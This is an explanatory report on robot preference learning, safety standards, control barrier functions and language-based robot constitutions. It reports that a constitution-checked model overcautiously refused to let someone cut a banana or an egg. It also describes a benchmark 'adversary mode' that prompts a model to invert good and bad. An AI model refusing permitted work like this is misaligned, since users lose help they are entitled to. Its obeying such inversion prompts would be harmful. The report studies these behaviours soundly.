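
A robot can learn about people's preferences before anyone gives it feedback, because people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before the robot enters it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this observation. Its main example is a vase standing in the way of the shortest route across a room. Nobody has told the robot to protect the vase, but the robot can infer that the people who live there care about it, because otherwise they would probably have knocked it over by now.

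Their method simulates the past. For each objective that a person might have, the program works out how somebody with that objective would have behaved before the robot arrived, and how likely that behaviour was to leave the room in its present state:

P(room now | objective) = Σ P(past actions | objective)

where the sum covers only the pasts that end with the room as the robot finds it. Objectives that make the present room likely gain weight. The robot then combines the inferred objective with the task it has been given.

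Suppose that a resident who doesn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of her trips across the room, and one who does care would knock it over on only 1% of trips. After one trip, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 0.50 to 0.66. After ten trips, the probability that the vase is still intact is about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰) if she doesn't care and 0.90 if she does, so the robot can be more than 99% sure that she cares. Similarly, a half-finished jigsaw that has stayed on the dinner table for three evenings suggests that people have been clearing plates around it.

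To infer preferences from the state of a room, a robot needs a rough estimate of how long people have been using it and a model of how their actions change things. The robot learns nothing from an intact vase on a high shelf, which would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it. The state of a shared room may also reflect the preferences of whoever tidied it last more than those of everyone who lives there. Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the program was given the effects of every action. Real rooms are much harder to simulate, though a robot can collect the basic evidence without bothering anyone.

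### Corrections and practice for vision-language-action models

The cup-carrying robot learns one or two weights, but a modern vision-language-action model has billions of parameters and no weight labelled "laptop", so its developers use human feedback differently. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account. It describes a model of the same name that the US start-up Physical Intelligence trained to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

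The researchers wanted to go beyond imitation because small errors accumulate. As Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025) explains, a robot that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place ends up in a situation a little different from any in its training data. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, which leads to an even less familiar situation. A robot trained to copy people therefore stays close to what they do only in situations that somebody recorded.

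Their method, RECAP, adds practice and corrections:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by teleoperation when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish, with a large penalty if the attempt is going to fail.
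3. The program uses these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, which measures whether the action made things go better than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input.
5. When the robot works, its input always includes the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went well.

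For example, suppose the value function predicts that an espresso will take another 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has used 10 steps to get 20 steps closer, so the advantage is +10. If the prediction is still 100, the advantage is −10. This lets the program trace a failure to its cause. A robot that grips the coffee machine's filter holder at a bad angle may fail only later, when it tries to insert the holder, but with a good value function the advantage turns negative at the moment of the grip.

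RECAP labels every human correction as positive, regardless of what the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but they acknowledge that interruptions are disruptive and that even experts are inconsistent. Taking control for a few seconds can fix a bad grip, but it can't easily make the whole task faster. The researchers therefore use corrections for large mistakes and let the robot learn the finer details through practice.

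Adding the robot's own experience to the training data more than doubled successes per hour on espresso making and a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. For box assembly, each round of training used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, and successes per hour doubled after two rounds. On folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP also beat two other ways of training the policy on the same data.

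Most of this is evidence that the robot became more competent. The value function is based on a written score that subtracts a point for every step and a large amount for failure. The company's researchers and raters decide what counts as success, and a robot that slowed down to let somebody pass would lose points. RECAP also uses corrections differently from the method for learning from pushes, in which the robot revises its estimate of what the cup's owner wants when she pushes the arm. When an operator takes over from π∗0.6, the model learns to repeat the operator's actions in similar situations, but the written score stays the same.

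One experiment came closer to teaching a preference. The base policy often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers counted only folds with a centred, upward-facing collar as successes, then ran two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections. The robot then succeeded 97% of the time. A household that preferred a different collar position could presumably teach that instead, but it would need a way to label hundreds of attempts.

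RECAP collects a batch of attempts and retrains the model before putting it back on the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that this makes it possible to check each new policy independently before going further. That is an advantage over changing the robot's behaviour after every action, especially if the robot works near people. It also means that a correction may take hours or longer to affect what the robot does.

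The successor, π0.7, learns from more detailed labels. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes training data in which each attempt is labelled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and the points where the robot made a mistake. These labels let the model learn from failures without treating them as examples to follow. People can also coach the model in words, one step at a time, and the developers can use those sessions to train a second policy that gives the instructions without a person. In *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, The Decoder reports that the robot failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without guidance but succeeded with coaching. The outlet also found a similar task in the training data, so it is unclear how much was new to the robot.

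Customers still do much of this work by hand. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published when the company opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, describes a common routine in which developers record demonstrations, train a model on them, test it on the robot, and choose what to record next by looking at where it failed. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. The developer decides what counts as a failure, so a nurse or resident affects the robot only if the developer asks for her opinion and turns it into data.

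### Comparisons that come with reasons

A quality score from 1 to 5 doesn't record what was good or bad about an attempt, and neither does an ordinary comparison between two attempts. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which is better overall, and their inconsistent answers give the reward model conflicting data.

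Freeform Preference Learning lets people name the qualities they want to judge, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, and choose a winner for each. The reward model takes both the attempt and the name of the quality, l, and training uses

P(A preferred to B on l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A | l) − r(B | l))))

This is the usual comparison formula with a separate score for each quality. It has no β because the network can scale the scores itself. Since the model processes the names of the qualities as language, it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. The policy then learns from all the attempts, each labelled with its scores, and a user can request high scores on particular qualities when the robot is working.

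The researchers tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, with 20 attempts per method on each task. Freeform Preference Learning beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points on average. Methods that learned only from success and failure put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down gently, which people care about but the success label didn't capture. Freeform Preference Learning also combined qualities in new ways. In a simulation, the training data showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one, and the policy learned to place it quickly on the right.

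The advantage was less clear in another simulated task, moving objects into containers. The method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary preferences given the same number of comparisons, and the margins of error overlapped. The method also requires more work from people. For the toast task, they gave more than 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 different labels. Each judgment took less time than an ordinary comparison because people made about five per viewing, but each pair took longer.

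Torne and colleagues also found they could change the robot's behaviour without retraining it, by asking for different target scores. A father expecting guests could ask for speed, and his daughter could ask for care with her puzzle. The method does not determine whose request the robot should follow, and somebody still has to choose suitable scores.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collect reasons in a simpler way. A person picks the better of two paths and ticks the reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model has to predict both the choice and the ticks. Its training loss is

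L = L(choice) + 0.2 × L(reasons) + 0.001 × L(regularisation)

where regularisation discourages very large scores and sudden changes in score from one moment to the next. It is useful because comparing whole paths doesn't determine how much each moment contributed. The policy then trains on the sum of a written task reward and the learned reward, with the learned part weighted at 0.1 or 0.2.

The experiment used 350 human answers and a simulated vehicle driving around obstacles in two dimensions, so its conditions were quite different from those a robot would face in a kitchen. The table gives the share of trips in which the vehicle reached its goal without a collision, and how often three people preferred its path without knowing which policy produced it. Both columns use the weight of 0.2.

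| What the reward model learned from | Successful trips | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices helped a great deal with what people preferred, but regularisation helped more and doesn't require reasons. The full method did keep the vehicle furthest from obstacles, at 2.18 units on average against 2.05 with regularisation alone. At the lower weight of 0.1, it also had the highest success rate, 78.3% against 75.0%. With so few scenes and judges, these differences are too small to show that the reasons are worth the extra effort.

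Naming separate qualities looks more promising than ticking reasons, partly because it can record what the losing attempt did better. In the toast example, Freeform Preference Learning can record that one attempt was cleaner and the other kept hold of the toast. Ticked reasons cover only why the winner won.

### What feedback costs and leaves out

A robot can learn from more than one kind of feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines the three kinds in its title. The comparison formula applies to all three because each is a comparison. An answer ranks one path above another, a push ranks the bent path above the planned one, and a demonstration ranks the chosen path above everything else the person could have done. If the laptop's owner answers one question in favour of path A and later takes path A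 herself when path B was open, the probability that w = 2 reaches 0.82, just as it would after two answers. Combining feedback is also useful because each kind leaves out different things.

| Feedback | What it costs the person | What it cannot convey |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Watching two behaviours for every answer | Why she chose one, or wishes that neither behaviour touches on |
| Comparison on named qualities | Thinking of the qualities and judging each one | How much of one quality to give up for another |
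| Physical push | Standing within reach and reacting in time | Which of several changes she intended |
| Takeover by teleoperation | Constant attention from a trained operator | Gradual improvements, such as a better overall speed |
| Demonstration | Doing the whole task, perhaps through an awkward robot arm | Her reasons, and what to do in situations that never came up |
| Success or failure label | Watching each attempt to the end | Which action caused the result, or anything the definition of success omits |
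| Step-by-step coaching | Staying nearby and giving instructions throughout | Details that are hard to put into words, such as the right grip |
| State of the surroundings | Nothing | Wishes that nobody has yet had the chance or the means to act on |

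## The argument for written requirements and engineered limits

A robot that has inferred a nurse's preferences from a few dozen answers and physical corrections may still be wrong about how hard it can safely bump into a patient. Safety engineers don't want the patient's safety to depend on that estimate. They argue that people can list most of the ways a machine might injure someone, even if they can't list everything they want from it. Engineers can then turn each hazard into a limit, such as a top speed, and test it before anyone buys the robot. The limit also holds whatever the robot learns later, as long as the learned software cannot change it.

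The hospital robot that divided 10 units of effort between speed and quiet shows how much one limit can help. When its score rewarded only speed, it put all 10 units into speed, which was worth 3.16 to the ward. If a written rule requires at least 3 units of quiet, the robot with the same bad score puts 7 units into speed and 3 into quiet, which is worth 4.38 out of a possible 4.47. Writing such a rule doesn't require knowing exactly how the ward weighs speed against quiet, but someone has to think of quiet and choose a sensible minimum. A minimum of 9 units would have limited the value to 4.00.

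### From a list of hazards to a set of limits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most international robot standards. Its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine. This makes sense because an arm holding a sponge is much less dangerous than the same arm holding a knife. Part 2 covers the design of the finished installation and emphasises risk assessment, as The Robot Report explains. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Its current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), deals mainly with mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry one.

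Risk assessment works in much the same way under both standards:

1. Engineers list the hazards of a robot model. BSI, the British standards body, suggests including battery charging, falls and collisions, navigation errors, and incorrect autonomous decisions.
2. They estimate how serious each harm would be and how likely it is.
3. They change the design to remove the hazard if they can.
4. They add protective measures, such as sensors that stop the robot, against the risk that remains.
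5. They warn users about whatever is left, and repeat the process until the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a drawer on a hospital robot could trap a patient's fingers. The best solution is a motor too weak to hurt anyone, because it protects patients even if the software fails. If the drawer needs a stronger motor, a sensor could reverse the drawer when it meets resistance. A warning label is the last choice, since a confused patient may not read it.

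The list can also cover harm to domestic animals and property, to which ISO (2014) extends the personal care standard where appropriate. The family cat in Russell's example would therefore belong in the risk assessment, although the engineers would probably be thinking about collisions with the robot. Safety work also continues after installation. A3, the US trade association for automation, has published a standard on what companies must do to operate industrial mobile robots safely from day to day, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

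Somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, usually a committee or a manufacturer's safety team that will never meet the patients and residents affected. Written requirements therefore reflect preferences too, but these are fixed in advance, and outsiders can read and dispute them.

### Speed, distance and force

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO had previously published these requirements in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Two of the main ways to protect people are to keep the robot far enough away to stop in time and to make sure that any contact is too gentle to injure them.

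The first method, speed and separation monitoring, requires a minimum distance that depends on how fast everyone is moving. In simplified form,

minimum distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, and travels 0.2 metres while braking. The person walks 0.8 metres in that half second, and the robot travels 0.1 metres before it starts to brake. With a margin of 0.1 metres for sensor error, the minimum distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 metres. If the robot moves at half the speed with the same brakes, the minimum distance falls to about 0.7 metres. So the robot can let the person come closer if it slows down first.

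The second method limits the force of a collision. The permitted force depends on the part of the body, because a push that the thigh can take might injure the face. If the skin and muscle act like a spring of stiffness k, and the person doesn't move away, a robot with moving mass m stays within a force limit F when its speed is at most

v = F / √(m × k)

With an illustrative limit of 100 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a moving mass of 4 kilograms, the top speed is 0.32 m/s. A moving mass of 16 kilograms would halve that speed. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the 2025 edition also divides industrial robots into two classes and specifies a maximum-force test for those in Class I.

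A certifier can approve such features without knowing every job the robot will do. Mantis Robotics (2026) says its MR-1 was the first fast industrial arm to be certified for use without a fence. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s and slows down when its sensors detect something approaching. SGS Fimko, an independent testing firm, issued the certificate.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s close to a person, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They also require a humanoid to be able to walk at 1 m/s or more on flat ground. At those speeds, a humanoid would take one minute to walk a 60-metre hospital corridor when it is empty and two minutes when there are people all the way along it. A pharmacist and a patient might disagree about whether the slower speed is worth the extra minute,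 but the same recommended limit applies to both.

The Chinese standards also set performance requirements, which are less reassuring. A robot must grasp rigid objects at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85% of the time. It could fail to grasp 15 of every 100 wine glasses and still pass. One of the people who drafted the standards told Beijing Daily that such figures are only a minimum.

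### Robots that fall over when they stop

Stopping an ordinary industrial arm makes it safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop can create a new hazard. Michele Silva, a safety engineer, says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, "It can fall over and crush you." The article reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, says its 80-kilogram humanoid will try to recover its balance after a fault and, if that fails, collapse onto itself.

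ISO is writing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. It covers any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels it has. A3's head of standards told ZDNet Korea (*휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it in about May 2028. That is fast for a standard, but companies are already putting humanoids into warehouses.

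| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | Household, healthcare and public service robots | Published |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Industrial robots, medical devices, toys, and anything faster than 20 km/h | Current edition |
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical applications | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
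| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Homes and other non-industrial settings | Committee draft under review in June 2026 |

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant for machines like Digit, the two-legged robot that carries totes for GXO. It doesn't cover NEO, the household humanoid, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, it refers readers to ISO 13482.

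But Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, identified gaps in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and called for a new standard for robots in public places. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the draft revision of ISO 13482 widens the scope to commercial service robots and includes conditions for physical contact with people. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval eleven months later.

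Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, doubts that the revision will be enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but has no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of people and robots working together. The complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, since ISO standards are voluntary and gain force only when customers or regulators demand them. The complaint about limits and tests is more serious, because the safety engineer's case depends on testable limits, and the standard may not supply them for the home.

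### A limit that the policy cannot override

Engineers can also build a limit into the software that controls the robot's movements. One way is a control barrier function, a formula that measures how much safety margin remains and restricts how quickly the robot may use it up. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person, and let d be the current distance in metres. The function is

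h = d − 0.5

so h is the remaining margin, and it reaches zero at the minimum distance. The robot must then always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing and γ is a rate that the engineer chooses. With γ = 1 per second and a current distance of 1.5 metres, the margin is 1.0 metre, so the robot may approach at no more than 1.0 m/s.

| Distance (m) | Remaining margin (m) | Maximum approach speed (m/s) |
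|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always approached as fast as the rule allowed would go from 1.5 metres to 0.87 metres in one second and to 0.55 metres in three. It would get closer and closer to 0.5 metres without crossing it. A higher γ would let it approach faster and slow down later.

A short program between the learned policy and the motors applies the formula. Many times a second, it checks the movement the policy outputs and replaces any that breaks the rule with the nearest one that satisfies it. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 0.8 m/s at a distance of 1.0 metre, the program reduces it to 0.5 m/s. It would leave a speed of 0.3 m/s unchanged. The program works the same way whether the policy came from demonstrations, comparisons or a spoken instruction, and it still enforces the limit when the reward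 model is bad.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.6 m/s when they are 1.0 metre apart, the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s, and it can't do so with a wall behind it. If its sensor overestimates distances by 0.2 metres, it may come within 0.3 metres of the person. A humanoid may also fall if it stops halfway through a step, so its limits have to account for balance.

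Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, points to another source of provable guarantees, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates the situations from which a robot can still avoid an accident. Methods that build safety into the learning process give weaker guarantees because, without extra assumptions about the environment, they typically satisfy their constraints only after training or allow some failures during it. This is a reason to keep the safety limit separate from the system that learns.

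### Which cup to throw away

The main objection to these limits is that they prevent injuries but leave most decisions open. A robot could follow every rule about speed, distance and force while throwing away a mug of tea that somebody had just made. It could enter a hospital room slowly, at a safe distance from the bed, while a nurse was helping the patient wash.

The hazards BSI lists for risk assessment include incorrect autonomous decisions, but engineers can't decide whether throwing away the mug was incorrect without knowing what its owner wanted. BSI also says that the personal care standard does not cover ethical issues, and the research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions.

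Even physical safety can depend on more than staying within limits. Bharadhwaj describes a robot moving a cup of water across a table with electronic equipment on it. A sensible person might move the equipment first. A limit on speed or tilt would make a spill less likely, but would not lead the robot to move the equipment.

Safety engineers could reply that people can write rules for these decisions too. A hospital could forbid its robots to enter a room when the door is closed, and a family could allow theirs to throw away only what is already in the bin. Such rules are easy to check and would have saved the mug, but they also make the robot less useful. A robot that can't go through a closed door can't collect a lab sample from the patient behind it, and every exception the hospital makes adds to the list that Russell says nobody can finish.

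A better reply is that the robot can learn within the limits. The cup-carrying robot could learn from pushes and comparisons how much its owner worries about her laptop, while a control barrier function kept the arm away from her face. If the robot misjudged this concern, it would take an annoying route but wouldn't hurt her. The limits would also make feedback safer to collect, because the robot could try unfamiliar routes while somebody stood nearby.

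This division of labour works for many tasks, but the limits and the preferences are not fully separate. If a patient dislikes having robots near her, the hospital could raise the robot's minimum distance from her from 0.5 metres to 1.0. The robot could then approach at only 0.5 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away. If she wants the robot to hand her a cup, it has to come closer than 0.5 metres, so engineers need a different rule for handovers, probably a limit on force. A reasonable design would let people's preferences tighten a limit freely but loosen it only in ways that engineers have already tested.

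### Certifying a robot that keeps changing

Traditional certification assumes that the robot a customer uses behaves like the one the certifier tested. A robot that learns from its owner may behave differently within a week. If learning affects only which mug the robot picks, the certificate for its speed limit is still valid. Certification is harder when learning affects the limits themselves, or when a customer or regulator wants assurance about the robot's behaviour as a whole.

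The EU's new Machinery Regulation concentrates on learning that affects safety. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body, and one is safety components that perform a safety function and whose behaviour wholly or partly evolves through machine learning. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

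Whether this category applies depends on what the learned component does. Suppose a robot uses a conventional laser scanner to keep its distance and a learned policy to fold laundry. The policy can keep learning without making the scanner a self-evolving safety component. But if the robot relies on a neural network to recognise people and slow down, and the network keeps learning, an outside body has to assess it. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep learning out of safety functions, as most safety engineers would advise anyway. It is less clear whether a network that learned everything before sale and then stays fixed counts as self-evolving.

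EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists several assessment procedures under the regulation. In a type-examination, an outside body examines a representative machine, and the manufacturer makes sure that the others match it. That suits a fixed design, but a self-evolving component could drift from the machine that passed. Full quality assurance, in which the outside body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for design and testing, seems better suited to a product that changes.

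The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more direct method for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Before sale, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

A powered exoskeleton that helps a patient walk could be a good candidate. A plan might allow the manufacturer to adjust the timing of each step within a tested range, and require a set number of supervised walks before each update. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that the FDA already requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical leg exoskeletons. But somebody has to predict the changes, which is hard when they will depend on the preferences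 of patients who have not yet used the device. The plans also cover only medical devices, so they would not help the maker of a laundry-folding robot.

Somebody has to examine the learned behaviour, whatever the procedure. Bharadhwaj proposes that human auditors watch a robot perform each task, divide the recording into short stretches, and fail any stretch that is unsafe or goes against people's preferences. The robot would then be sold with a specification sheet showing the share of stretches that passed for each task, so a hospital could see, for example, that a robot was better at carrying linen than at handing over drinks.

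The sheet would be more useful if it separated minor failures from serious ones. A pass rate of 96% might mean that the other 4% of stretches were slightly slow, or that the robot spilled water on a patient in each of them. The sheet would also go out of date whenever the robot learned a new policy. Bharadhwaj also suggests letting auditors replace the robot's objective during training when they see bad behaviour, but concedes that this isn't yet practical. Nobody can watch a robot train for hours or days, and changing the objective partway through can disrupt the learning.

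### A few policies for many people

Auditing becomes much more expensive if every user has a different policy. If checking one exoskeleton policy takes 200 supervised walks, then 30 patients with individual policies need 6,000 walks, while three shared policies need 600. Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, designed a method called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering) to produce such a small set. It works as follows:

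1. Each user watches short clips of robot movement and labels each one good or bad.
2. The program sets the labels aside and trains a network on everyone's clips to predict how the robot's state will change from one moment to the next. This gives it a compact description of movement that labelling mistakes cannot affect.
3. The company deploying the robot chooses the number of groups. Each group gets its own reward model, and the program assigns each user to the group whose model best explains her labels.
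4. The program retrains each reward model on its members' labels. Other users' labels count 5% as much, which keeps the model of a small group from overfitting. It then reassigns the users and repeats.
5. It trains one policy for each group.

The program models the probability that a user labels a clip good as 1 / (1 + exp(−R)), where R is the group's average score for the clip. Suppose a patient labels three clips good, good and bad. Group A's model scores them 1, 1 and −1, which gives her labels a probability of 0.73³ = 0.39. Group B's model scores them −1, 1 and 1, which gives a lower probability of 0.27 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.05, so the program assigns her to group A.

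Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four standard simulated walking and running robots, with 30 simulated users. Each user weighted three qualities differently, such as stability, energy efficiency and a regular gait, and called a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5 out of 1. With 50 labels from each user, PREC sorted the users into coherent groups better than the alternatives did, especially when there were more groups. On a common measure of how well separated groups are, with a maximum of 1, PREC scored 0.64 for two groups and 0.54 for five. The best alternatives scored 0.62 and 0.27, even though they had direct access to the three qualities and PREC did not.

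Policies for three or five groups also satisfied users more than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones, on average and among the worst-off 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes. Each individual policy had only 50 or 100 labels to learn from, so PREC's advantage might shrink or disappear if each user gave thousands.

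Some users still did badly. On the simulated four-legged robot, satisfaction averaged 0.47 across PREC's versions with two, three and five groups, but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30% of users. Those users would have labelled most of their own robot's behaviour as bad. How much a company owes people whose wishes fit no large group is a question of fairness between users, and PREC leaves it to whoever chooses the number of groups.

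Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work. Their simulated users differed only in how they weighed three qualities, whereas a real patient might mind something else, such as motor noise. The researchers also did not measure the cost of validating a policy or check whether any policy was safe. The calculated reduction in testing is plausible, but no regulator has yet accepted a robot on this basis.

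Still, the idea suggests a way for a certified robot to adapt after sale. If a patient's preferences change, the robot could switch to another policy from the approved set and never run an untested one. A patient whose wishes match none of the approved policies would have to wait for the manufacturer to train and validate another.

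## The argument for general-purpose models instructed in words

A patient whose wishes match none of her robot's approved policies could also tell the robot what she wants. This works if the robot runs on a general-purpose model that understands both what she says and what she leaves unsaid. Supporters of such models agree with Russell that nobody can list every requirement of a home or a hospital ward, but they think a full list is unnecessary because the recipes, nursing manuals, accident reports and novels in the models' training data already contain most of the requirements. The owner adds some written principles and a spoken request. Developers may still use comparisons and corrections to train the model, but each household should need to provide few of its own.

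Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove, not giving peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy, and keeping a wine glass upright on its way to the table. In 2009, they recall, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots because the laws were in English, which nobody knew how to program, but current models take English as input.

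The proposal keeps engineered limits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an earlier Google DeepMind model in which semantic reasoning sits in a layer above physical safety systems such as collision avoidance. The argument is therefore mainly against preference learning.

### How a robot constitution works

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put before each request to the model. *AutoRT* (2024) described an early one. In that system, a large general-purpose model proposed tasks for a group of robots based on their camera images, then checked its proposals against the constitution. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues point out that this limits how many rare dangers the rules can cover.

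In the version Sermanet and colleagues tested, a check works like this:

1. The model receives the constitution, a camera image, a short description of the situation and a proposed action.
2. It answers whether the action breaks the constitution.
3. If so, it cites the rule, gives a reason and suggests a safer action.

In one example, a robot chef is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged this as a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first. Sermanet and colleagues also outlined, but did not build, a robot in which a separate model makes this check and blocks any action that fails it.

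Changing the behaviour of a robot instructed in words can take one line of text. A factory could tell its robots to freeze whenever people are around, and a hospital, where that rule would stop all work, could leave it out. By contrast, Physical Intelligence's robot needed 1,200 attempts to learn which way up to fold a collar, although some of that practice went into the folding itself.

Sermanet and colleagues had models write the rules too, to cover more dangers than a person would think of. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A model proposed a change to make the scene risky, such as putting a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it. The model wrote several situations to go with the picture, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad instructions. A program merged the rules into one list, adding a new rule only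 if it didn't repeat or contradict one already there.

Finally, a model looked for cases where each rule failed and amended the rule to handle them. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that obeyed it literally would refuse life-saving surgery to a patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

Applying rules of this kind still takes common sense. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. It also refused to let somebody cut an egg, because the constitution protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a mistake, but they treat the egg refusal as a moral question on which people disagree.

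### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The same process produced the test questions for the ASIMOV benchmark. One part pairs pictures with instructions, another draws on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, and a third contains ethical dilemmas. People voted on whether each instruction was undesirable, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the vote. The table shows some of Gemini 1.5 Pro's results.

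| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In adversary mode, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the normal and adversary modes with the longest constitution, compared with 58.6% with no constitution. The normal-mode score matters more for a family whose robot nobody has tampered with, and the longest constitution raises that score by only about four percentage points. Even that comparison is a little unfair to the model with no constitution, because it had to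 judge whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

These results support the claim that the model already has most of the common sense it needs, since two lines about being a good person did slightly better in normal mode than 128 detailed rules. The results are less encouraging for the idea that people can check constitutions. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before using it, but the longest is roughly 50,000 words, which is more than any ward manager will read.

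Newer models have been better at some of these tasks than at others. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on a new benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at naming the likely injury in a written scenario. They did worse at spotting risks in video, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The best score for judging whether an action would make an injury more or less likely was only 74%.

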